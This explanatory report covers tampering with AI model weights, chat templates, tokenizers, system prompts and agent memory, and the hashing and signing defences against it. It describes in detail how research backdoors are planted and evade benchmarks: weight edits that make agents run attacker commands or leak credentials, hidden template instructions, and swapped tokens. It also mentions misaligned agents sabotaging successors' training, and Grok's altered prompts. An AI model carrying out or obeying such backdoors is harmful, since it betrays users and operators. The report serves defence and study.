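# Tampering with AI model weights and stored configuration: integrity checks, signing, backup and recovery

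## What an AI system stores and how it can be changed

A large language model produces text by passing its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and largely determine what the model does. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Much smaller files and settings, called the stored configuration, also shape the model's behaviour. They include the standing instructions the model receives and the record of which version is live. Anyone who can overwrite these files can change how the system behaves for every user at once, until somebody restores the old contents. By contrast, a cunning request typed into a chatbot usually affects only one conversation.

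Most of the tools for protecting models come from older work on protecting stored files. Inspecting a model's weights, however, reveals unusually little. A programmer can read altered source code and often see what the alteration does, but nobody can do that with eight gigabytes of weights. Defenders therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a file has changed since someone approved it, or how the model behaves under test.

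### What is on disk

Most of the sizes below come from a typical model folder in a public directory at Synchrotron SOLEIL, a French research laboratory. The adapter and the chat template come from *mlops-basic* and *custom_generate_example*, two repositories on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models.

| Stored item | What it does | Example size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hold the numbers learned in training | 4.6 GB and 3.5 GB |
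| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that adjust a base model | 76 MB |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens, the units the model works on | 11 MB |
| Architecture file | Describes the model's structure to the loading software | 1.8 kB |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the marked-up string the model expects | 2.5 kB |
| Generation settings | Control how the system picks each next token | 243 bytes |
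| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's input | Varies |
| Version registry | Records which version of the model servers should fetch | Varies |
| Agent memory | Keeps what the system has noted from earlier work | Grows with use |

Even small files can be essential to running a model. The loading software needs the architecture file to rebuild the model before it can load any weights. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a missing or inconsistent architecture file often stops the model from starting, however good the weights are. The generation settings are even smaller, but they control how the system chooses each token. In one example, Hugging Face's *Model save*, they make the system draw at random from the 64 likeliest candidates (`top_k`), and only from the most probable group whose chances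 add up to 95 per cent (`top_p`).

Weights and configuration are not always in separate files. A chat template is a small program, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that GGUF, a popular single-file format for compressed models, stores it in the same file as the weights. Adapters are weights, but they are usually distributed separately, so a malicious adapter can change what a model does without changing the base weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about the whole supply chain. An integrity check that covers only the large files would miss a malicious adapter.

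Tampering with agent memory is hard to detect because normal use changes the memory every day, leaving no single correct version to compare it with. Finished weights, by contrast, should never change, so any difference is suspicious.

### From the training cluster to the accelerator

A model is first trained on a cluster, a large group of specialised chips called accelerators. The training job updates the weights at every step and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that often includes the data needed to resume training. Both the job and the engineers who run it can change the weights at this stage. Verification is hard because the weights are supposed to change, so there is no stable version to check them against.

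The finished checkpoint then moves to storage that administrators and anyone else with the right credentials can write to. There is usually more than one copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, considers five environments that hold weights, including training, internal research and the premises of outside customers. The second of the report's five security levels still allows for "multiple untracked copies" on the internal network.

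Organizations can also expose write access to storage by accident. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security company Wiz, describes a download link that Microsoft researchers had published alongside some image-recognition models. The link gave full control over an entire cloud storage account, including the power to delete or overwrite the models. It first appeared in the public code repository in July 2020, and in October 2021 its expiry date was extended to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. The account had looked private throughout because the cloud service kept no record of who had issued such links. Wiz describes what an attacker could have done but reports no actual tampering. Microsoft's assurance, quoted by Fortune (2023), concerns customer data and internal services, so it does not establish whether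 the model files were still the originals. Checking this would require a copy or fingerprint of each file from before the link was published.

The model goes from storage to a registry, the catalogue from which servers fetch it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate here that checks an artifact's identity and the evidence about it before deployment. Ideally, only an automated build account can publish to the registry. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intruder who steals the registry's credentials and publishes a poisoned model under the label "latest". When the servers restart, they fetch whatever carries that label and so install the poisoned model. More people could change a model hosted on a public site. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) names a malicious maintainer,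 someone using a compromised publishing account, and someone who intercepts the download.

The inference server, the machine that answers users' requests, keeps its own copy of the model on disk and loads it into accelerator memory to run it. Its administrators can write to both, as can anyone who gains their privileges. An intruder may also be able to make the server load a different model, without altering the original, by changing the setting that specifies the model's location. A change made directly in memory leaves the file on disk intact, so checking the file before loading cannot reveal it. Such a change normally lasts until the server reloads the model, whereas a change in the registry spreads to every server that fetches from it.

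### Why weight security has mostly meant preventing theft

Information security traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies these three goals to AI. Confidentiality means that weights, training data and users' inputs stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the machinery that handles them. Availability means that the system works when people need it. For a single file, integrity means more narrowly that the contents have not changed since a stated time. Stealing a copy of the weights therefore breaches confidentiality but not integrity.

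Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies protect availability because outages cost them money, and that confidentiality has RAND's framework, but integrity has nothing comparable. RAND's study lists 38 ways of getting at weights, all with theft in mind, and treats integrity and availability as important but out of scope. This focus is sensible because weights are the product of an enormous investment (the study cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), and a thief can then run the model for a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize and take with them. Later work often keeps the same focus. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker has already broken into the inference server and reached the unencrypted weights,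 and examines how they might get the weights out.

Some defences against theft, such as strict access rules and logs, also work against tampering. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes illicit copying easier to spot, and its fourth security level adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. But neither helps against a tamperer, who sends data in and may need to send only a new chat template of a few kilobytes. Tampering also matters for openly released models. RAND reasonably excludes these, since nobody gains by hiding a copy of something public, but everyone who downloads one has an interest in knowing that the copy is genuine.

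### Erasure, sabotage and subversion

Suppose a software company runs its own coding model, and an intruder gains write access to it. The intruder might delete the weights, an attack on availability known as erasure. The company will notice as soon as a server tries to load the weights, and how much it loses depends on its backups.

The intruder might instead damage the model so that it still runs but solves fewer problems. Banerjee and Aarne use the term *model sabotage* for degrading a model's capabilities or performance. They consider it relatively easy to detect because standard tests will show the drop. In a separate essay, Banerjee is a little less confident, noting that some damage could hurt real work without lowering test scores, and that a lower score may not show where the damage is.

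In *model subversion*, the attacker embeds malicious behaviour so that the model serves the attacker's interests. The company's model might write code as well as before but leave a security hole in the login system whenever a particular client's name appears. Behaviour activated by a trigger like this is called a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also count as subversion a consistent political slant, which repeated questioning will reveal, and a "secret loyalty", where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat because scheming is so hard to detect.

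Attackers who want a backdoor face a trade-off between reach and concealment. Banerjee thinks testing before release would quite plausibly catch a backdoor that fired in every American codebase. One that fires only on an obscure string such as "var_47" is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the string.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a file that, in practice, changes whenever the file does. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any input, even a weight file of several gigabytes, into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins with 185f8db3. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the weight file's hash with a trusted reference value before the model starts.

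If an intruder can replace both the model and its recorded hash, the two will match and the comparison will not detect the change. Digital signatures address this with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the mechanism. Let the public key be the pair 3 and 33, and the private key 7. Suppose the file's hash, shrunk for the example, is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

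4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The signature is 16. To check it, anyone can use the public key:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

The signature yields 4, which matches the file's hash. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature still yields 4 and the check fails. Making a new signature that passes requires the private key. Anyone could work out the private key in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11, so real RSA keys commonly use numbers more than 600 digits long to make factoring infeasible.

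To protect a whole model, the producer signs a manifest, which lists the model's files and the hash of each. The verifier in *BadEngram* (2026) checks the manifest's signature, recomputes every hash, and does not load the model if a file is missing, added or changed. In a test, it accepted the original model and rejected it after the researchers altered six blocks of weights. This check does not protect against a model that was already malicious when signed, a compromised signing system, or changes made after the check.

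### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the outside intruders most likely to attempt an integrity attack, because they have the money, the patience and a record of similar operations. They doubt that ordinary criminals will try, because theft and ransomware pay better. That may be true of subtle alterations, but criminals could also use ordinary ransomware against a company's checkpoints, encrypting them and demanding payment. Attacks may also come to require less skill. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether an attacker could ask a general-purpose model to edit the weights.

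Insiders don't need to break in, and RAND's interviewees generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk, though the interviewees disagreed about much else. RAND adds that much of this risk comes from people who mean no harm, as with the Microsoft link. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, but they also worry about junior engineers with direct access to the weights.

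A supplier is anyone whose model, adapter or converted file an organisation installs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that attackers can offer maliciously designed models for others to build on. Some suppliers are volunteers, who produce many of the compressed versions that people run, while developers tend to release the full-size weights. The customer installs the file willingly, and a valid signature from the supplier shows only where the file came from.

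Finally, an AI agent, a model that can use tools and edit files, may change the stored files. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, interfering with the training of its successor. NIST describes how hostile instructions planted in material that an agent reads can hijack it. An agent can also make a mistake. In each case the agent may be using permissions that someone deliberately gave it, so the storage system would allow the change.

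### Why stored files need their own defences

Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning at the top of their list, ahead of direct tampering. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns from them. Much of that data comes from the open web, so the attacker may need no inside access. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. They argue that direct changes to weights leave clear traces. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise causes a jump in the model's error that stands out against the developer's records.

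This is convincing for the changes they mention, but both are crude. An edit aimed at one behaviour need not zero anything or noticeably raise the average error. The argument also assumes that the developer checks the model. Banerjee concedes that companies in a hurry may not, and somebody who downloaded the model from a public site probably has no training records to consult. An attacker may also prefer write access to poisoning, because someone who can replace the files can test the altered model first and choose when to install it, whereas a poisoner cannot be sure that the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect.

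Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for the *model swap*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. Protecting the training data does not prevent this attack. They recommend signed checkpoints, regular comparison of the running model with a reference hash, and approval by more than one person before deployment. They raise a similar worry about the system prompt, because a substituted prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. An attacker who had poisoned the training data could then activate the backdoor in every conversation that used the prompt by changing one line of text.

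## What changing the weights can do

Changing a tiny fraction of a model's weights can determine what the model does. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Lazarus, which makes a model issue an attacker's command whenever a chosen phrase appears. They rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (small computing units) in a single layer of a model with 8 billion weights.

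TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes an earlier demonstration that used ten neurons in the same model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind Lazarus, asked the edited model to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a command to download and run a script from elsewhere.

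Each neuron has three lists of weights, and in a model of this size each list usually holds 4,096 numbers. Ten neurons therefore come to:

10 × 3 × 4,096 = 122,880 numbers

This is about 0.0015 per cent of the 8 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, the edit changes roughly 250 kB of a 16 GB file. The seven-neuron version changes 86,016 numbers, or 0.0011 per cent.

### How one neuron can decide the next word

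A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through layers that each add something to it. Feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical model, contain thousands of neurons that operate in parallel. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming list, and the stronger its response, the more it adds.

In most current models, two of the neuron's three lists of weights determine the strength of the response, known as the activation. Let h be the incoming list and g and u these two lists of weights. The notation g·h means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Then:

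activation = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The silu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so it works as a soft gate. If u·h is 2, the activation is about −0.0009 when g·h is −10 and about 20 when g·h is +10, some 22,000 times larger in magnitude. The model then multiplies the neuron's third list by the activation and adds the result to h.

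After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion is exponential, so adding 10 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 22,000. A neuron in the last layer might raise one token's score by 1 for each unit of activation (ignoring a rescaling step). With the same weights, its effect then depends on the input. An input that produces an activation of −0.0009 changes the token's odds by less than 0.1 per cent, while one that produces an activation of 20 can raise the token's probability from one in a million to 99.8 per cent.

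Lazarus edits the final feed-forward layer, where no later layer can dilute what a neuron adds. It rewrites dormant neurons, which models have plenty of. Switching these off barely affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 neurons at once in two of the three models they studied and measured the effect with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It stayed below 0.001, which means that the tokens the original model would have chosen became, on average, no more than about 0.1 per cent less likely. Rewriting only seven neurons can let an attacker run a command on the user's machine.

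The researchers also prove more generally that rewriting one neuron per token is enough to make a model produce a fixed sequence of tokens, provided that its internal state when the trigger is present differs clearly enough from its state on ordinary text. The proof excludes tokens that the model could never rank first. The theorem also limits the side effects. If switching off the chosen neurons causes an average KL divergence of κ on ordinary text, the whole edit moves on average at most √(κ/2) of the probability between tokens, plus an amount that the attacker can make as small as they like. For κ = 0.001, the first term is about 2 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker took into account.

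A longer command needs more neurons, but a short one can do as much harm because it can fetch a longer program that runs with all the agent's access. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent's permissions limit the damage, not the size of the edit. If the same model only answered questions in a chat window, the command would just appear as odd text.

### From editing facts to planting commands

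Researchers were editing weights directly for years before Lazarus, often to change what a model knows. As Zeng and colleagues recount, Dai and colleagues linked individual facts to particular feed-forward neurons in 2022. In the same year, Meng and colleagues identified weights through which a model recalls a fact and altered them, and by 2023 they could change thousands of facts at once. The 2022 method adds a correction to one of the model's weight matrices, W, built from just two lists of numbers, p and q. For an input x, the matrix used to give Wx, and it now gives:

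Wx + (q·x)p

The correction may alter every number in the matrix, but it changes the result only for inputs x where q·x is not zero. Counting the altered weights would therefore overstate the effect of this edit, just as it understates the effect of Lazarus.

Others used direct editing to plant hidden behaviour. Dumford and Scheirer put a backdoor into an image classifier this way in 2020. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to repeat one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. BadEdit, a 2024 method, adapted fact editing to plant backdoors in language models. According to Zeng and colleagues, edits of this kind give less control over the exact wording as the target text gets longer. That hardly matters for a false fact, but Lazarus was designed for exact computer commands,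 which usually fail if one token is wrong.

### Two larger edits

Some recent models contain a large memory table and use the last few tokens of the text to look up values in it. A gate controls how much of each value enters the main calculation. In *BadEngram*, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu left the table unchanged and altered only the weights that process the retrieved values and control the gate. These made up 32.8 million of the 176 billion weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 0.019 per cent.

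The aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests when a meaningless code phrase appeared. The altered model complied with 55 of 115 requests from one standard test set when the phrase was present, and with only one when it was absent. The phrase alone had little effect on the original model, which complied with about 3.5 per cent of requests. A second altered copy, trained for a different test set, complied with 32 of 50 requests with the phrase and none without it.

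To check that the altered component was responsible, the researchers built a much smaller model, with 14.2 million weights, that chose between five tools. The trigger made the altered version pick the attacker's tool 96.6 per cent of the time. When they replaced the values retrieved from memory with the original ones, leaving the trigger in place, the rate fell to 0.15 per cent. When they fed the altered memory's output into the original model, the rate returned to 96.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that changing only one component can control the output of an otherwise untouched model, at least one that small.

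In the security company ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, Prince Chaddha used a more familiar method, training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and merging it into the weights. Merging makes small changes to many weights, so this edit changed far more of them than Lazarus did. The work cost less than $50. Chaddha ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it handled normal requests correctly but sent out the project's credentials when the trigger phrase appeared. Many people would willingly install such a file. "Abliterated" models, which have been altered to no longer refuse requests, are popular downloads, and their users expect the weights to differ from the official release.

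| Experiment | Model | Change to the weights | With the trigger | Ordinary use, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus (Zeng and colleagues) | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 neurons, about 0.001% | Full command in 99.7% of recorded sessions | No command in 2,169 sessions |
| Lazarus (Zeng and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-27B | 6 neurons | Full command in 83.7% of recorded sessions | 37 of 88 terminal tasks solved (original: 41) |
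| *BadEngram* | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.019% | Complied with 48% and 64% of harmful requests | 84 of 100 factual questions right (original: 87) |
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Merged adapter, small changes to many weights | Malicious command in 50 of 50 tests | Correct action in 50 of 50 tests |

BadEngram changed about 380 times as many numbers as the seven-neuron Lazarus edit but succeeded less often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because getting a model to comply with many different harmful requests is harder than getting it to produce one fixed command. Still, the number of weights changed would not have predicted which edit worked more reliably.

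### What ordinary tests showed

Crude overwriting degrades a model's output on almost every input, so nearly any benchmark will detect it. A backdoor is much harder to catch this way. If one test question in a million happens to contain its trigger, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1 per cent chance of including the trigger at all.

Lazarus directly compares a clumsy edit with a careful one. Zeng and colleagues measured their edit to Nemotron-Terminal-8B before and after a refining step that adjusted only the neurons they had already rewritten and left the number of altered weights unchanged. In one test, the KL divergence on ordinary sessions was 2.82 before refining. This means the tokens the original model would have chosen became about 17 times less likely on average, and users would probably notice that something was wrong. After refining, the divergence was 0.0022, and those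 tokens were only about 0.2 per cent less likely.

The refined edits had little effect on benchmark scores. On the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen3.6-27B was correct on 65.8 per cent of attempts, and its two edited copies scored 65.8 and 65.4 per cent. The edited copies each solved four fewer terminal tasks than the original, but with one attempt at each of 88 tasks, chance alone could easily produce that gap. Chance could also easily explain the three extra questions that the BadEngram model got wrong. These small drops may be real, but nobody could identify a tampered model from them, especially without having tested the original.

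Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance on open models: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Comparing the files' hashes with those of the originals would expose all of these edits. Papailiopoulos says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires the original weights.

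### How far the demonstrations go

The Lazarus success rates in the table come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the edited model a transcript and checked whether its predictions contained the whole command, which is easier than making a live agent carry it out. An agent's software also accepts commands only in its own format, and an attacker may not know which agent the victim uses. When Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B to work across many formats, it succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with one agent, 26 per cent with another, and 40 per cent with a third whose format was not used in training. ProjectDiscovery tested its model in a working agent, but had trained the model for that agent's instructions and tools.

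The tests without triggers also do not rule out accidental firing. Even if the backdoor never fires in 2,169 ordinary sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the backdoor in an agent that handles thousands of sessions a day might fire by mistake several times a day and expose the attacker. ProjectDiscovery's 50 clean tests are much weaker evidence, because the error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

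All of these experiments used open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Similar attacks seem to work across different designs. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, planted a backdoor in five open models, using a single adapter for each. But an attack that works on one model may be less reliable on another. With 23 training examples, Lazarus worked in 98.8 per cent of triggered sessions on the 8-billion-weight Nemotron model but only 51 per cent on the 27-billion-weight Qwen. More examples raised the Qwen figure to 83.7 per cent.

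The planted behaviours were also fairly simple. The models could already write commands or answer harmful questions, and the edits changed when they did so. ProjectDiscovery chose its model partly because it could already use tools. None of the experiments produced anything like the secret loyalty that worries Banerjee and Aarne. They show that a small edit can have a large effect, but not that it can produce every effect an attacker might want.

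An attacker also needs write access to the weights, or a victim who will install an altered copy. Access is probably the main obstacle, because the rest is becoming easier. Lazarus doesn't require full retraining, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered its core idea autonomously in February 2026.

Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research warrants preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He is right that nobody has shown such attacks to be common, but the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance because victims of a good backdoor have no reason to look for it. Attackers may also have had easier options. The security company Synacktiv describes malicious models on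 Hugging Face that hid code in a pickle file, an older format that can run programs when loaded. An attacker who can take over a machine that way has little need to edit the weights. Editing them may become more attractive as developers move to file formats that hold only numbers.

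## What changing the stored configuration can do

Changing the stored configuration can completely change a model's behaviour, even if every weight stays the same. The weights only turn a sequence of tokens into scores for the next token. The configuration determines which tokens go in, how the software uses the scores to choose the next token, and which model runs. It is also easier to edit than the weights because most of it is plain text.

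The last column of this table assumes a check that compares only the weights with a recorded hash.

| Component | What an edit can do | Would the check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add or remove standing instructions | No |
| Chat template | Insert hidden instructions into chosen conversations | No, unless the hash covers a whole GGUF file |
| Tokenizer | Make the model read or write one word as another | No, with the same exception |
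| Adapter | Anything that editing the weights can do | Not if it covers only the base model |
| Generation settings | Make answers more random or less thorough | No |
| Version pointer | Make servers load a different model | Depends on where the expected hash comes from |
| Agent memory | Supply false facts or lasting instructions | No |

### Three failures of Grok's system prompt

The best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users found a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had pushed the change without asking for confirmation, believing it would help. Babuschkin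 also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line immediately after people pointed it out, though the company gave no exact times.

Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read Grok's prompt. That access did expose the change, but only after Grok had begun answering the public with the altered prompt. Nothing inside xAI had stopped the change, and Babuschkin announced no new safeguards in the posts that Nolan quotes.

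Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody again edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's statement that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?". She told Newsday (2025) that the near-identical answers looked hard-coded, and that whoever was responsible had probably made them appear far more often than intended. If Grok had brought up the subject only when asked about South Africa, users might have taken its answers as normal.

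The Decoder (2025) reports that the replies continued for several hours and that xAI restored the previous prompt. The replies had stopped by Thursday. Late that day, nearly two days after the edit, xAI published an explanation saying that someone had circumvented its review process. It did not name the person. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and said it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

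The third failure occurred on 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok also accused a woman in a video of celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas, although what appears to be the same video was online by 2021. xAI traced the behaviour to a different cause, an update of its own that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

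According to the statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engineers found the harmful lines by removing parts of the instructions and testing the result. They then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI said that the February and May edits broke its rules, while the July failure came from a mistake in an update it had chosen to make. Stricter control over who may edit the prompt could have prevented the first two, but for the July update, xAI needed to test the complete set of instructions before release.

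### Quieter changes and outside access

Grok's failures were conspicuous. In the spring of 2026, by contrast, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. The weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the surrounding product:

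- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. It removed the line on 20 April.

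Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the added line, but a broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3 per cent. An intruder trying to sabotage the product could have made the same edit, and it would have been just as hard to notice.

Outsiders can reach prompts too, especially when a company keeps them in an ordinary database. In February 2026 an AI agent built by the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained write access to the database that held Lilli's system prompts, and a single command could have rewritten them. CodeWall says it tested only enough to confirm the flaws. D'Angelo cautions in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the public record supports the general account but does not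 prove every step. McKinsey said it fixed the flaws within hours and that a forensic investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data.

CodeWall also claims that an altered prompt "leaves no log trail". That is too strong as a general rule. A database can record every write, but someone has to turn on this logging and check the records.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a program that every message passes through, so it can treat some messages differently from others. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), from the security company Pillar Security, demonstrates this with an altered template in a GGUF copy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The copy told jokes and answered general questions normally, but when a user asked for a web page, the template added an instruction that made the model include a malicious script.

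A careful user could easily have missed the change. A model's page on Hugging Face often offers several compressed versions, but the site displayed the template from only the first file. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a malicious one in the version that most people download. Hugging Face told Fogel that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, said that users are responsible for choosing trusted models.

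*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* later measured the effect on 18 models. The researchers asked factual questions with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". Neither the phrase nor the altered template made much difference alone. Together they cut average accuracy from about 90 to 15 per cent, because the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The added code was less than ten lines long and worked in all four programs the researchers tried for running models.

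The same method worked on agents. In a simulated online shop, a browsing agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as usual. On a standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's instruction in 61 and 69 per cent of cases, but Qwen3-8B did so in only 19 per cent. The researchers attribute most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B to its reasoning before acting, which either covered only the user's task or ran out of tokens. They do not regard this as a safety feature, because in the successful attacks its reasoning explicitly gave priority to the hidden instruction.

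Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files, because the scans look for malicious code and these templates contained only ordinary conditions and text. Changing a template would change the hash of the complete GGUF file, but the compressed versions that volunteers make often have no official hash for comparison.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer pairs pieces of text with numbers. In an example from NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, "deny" has the number 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If someone changes the number for "deny" to 3499, the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". An edit can also alter the output, so that the model correctly outputs the number for "deny" but the software prints "allow". A log that keeps only the text may not show what went wrong, so NVIDIA recommends recording the token numbers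 too.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) showed that changing a single tokenizer entry can alter an agent's actions. One edit routed every web address the model wrote through another server, another turned a request to list files into a command to delete one, and a third added an extra command to every tool call. The deletion was fairly easy to spot because it appeared in the model's reply. The extra command was harder to spot because it contacted the attacker's server, which sent back an instruction not to mention the command.

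Fine-tuning does not remove such an edit, because it normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes a related danger when developers transplant a tokenizer from one model to another. A single donor model with a planted token supported successful attacks on 13 other models. This is partly an attack on weights, since each token has its own row of them, and training an adapter afterwards was not enough to fix it. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that an altered tokenizer may also raise the cost of running a model by splitting the same text into two or three times as many tokens.

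ControlPlane reports that HiddenLayer, the company that published Divyanshu's work, knew of no public scanner for altered tokenizers. A finished model's tokenizer should not change, so anyone with a trusted hash of the original can check it as easily as the weights and hardly needs a scanner.

### Adapters, generation settings and version pointers

If ProjectDiscovery had distributed its malicious adapter separately instead of merging it, the base weights would still have matched the official hash. Operators therefore need a separate hash for each adapter and a record of which adapters the server may load.

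Generation settings cannot add a hidden instruction, but they can ruin a model's work. Before choosing a token, the software usually divides every score by a number called the temperature. Suppose a model is writing a program, and at each step the correct token scores 7 points more than its only rival:

- At temperature 1, the odds in favour of the correct token are e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. The model writes 100 tokens without a mistake 91 per cent of the time.
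- At temperature 2, the odds fall to e³·⁵, or about 33 to 1. The model now manages 100 correct tokens only 5 per cent of the time.

A `top_p` setting of 95 per cent would exclude the rival token in both cases, so a saboteur would have to change that as well. Ordinary tests should reveal such severe damage if they use the live settings, but a test program that sets its own temperature would not detect it.

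The version pointer may be a registry label, a folder path, or a database rule that sends certain requests to certain models. Another example, from NVIDIA, is pointing software to a different cache, the folder where it keeps downloaded files. NVIDIA recommends checking files when the software loads them as well as in storage.

Whether a hash helps depends on how the server finds the expected value. If the server looks up the hash listed beside whichever version the pointer names, every listed version will pass, including an old one with known faults. Identifying the model in the deployment record by its hash, instead of by a label such as "latest", is safer. An intruder would then have to alter the deployment record, which the company can guard more closely.

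### Agent memory

An agent's software copies relevant memories into the model's input, so a false memory can work like an extra line in the system prompt. If a purchasing agent has saved a supplier's bank details, an attacker who changes the account number in the memory store could redirect every later payment.

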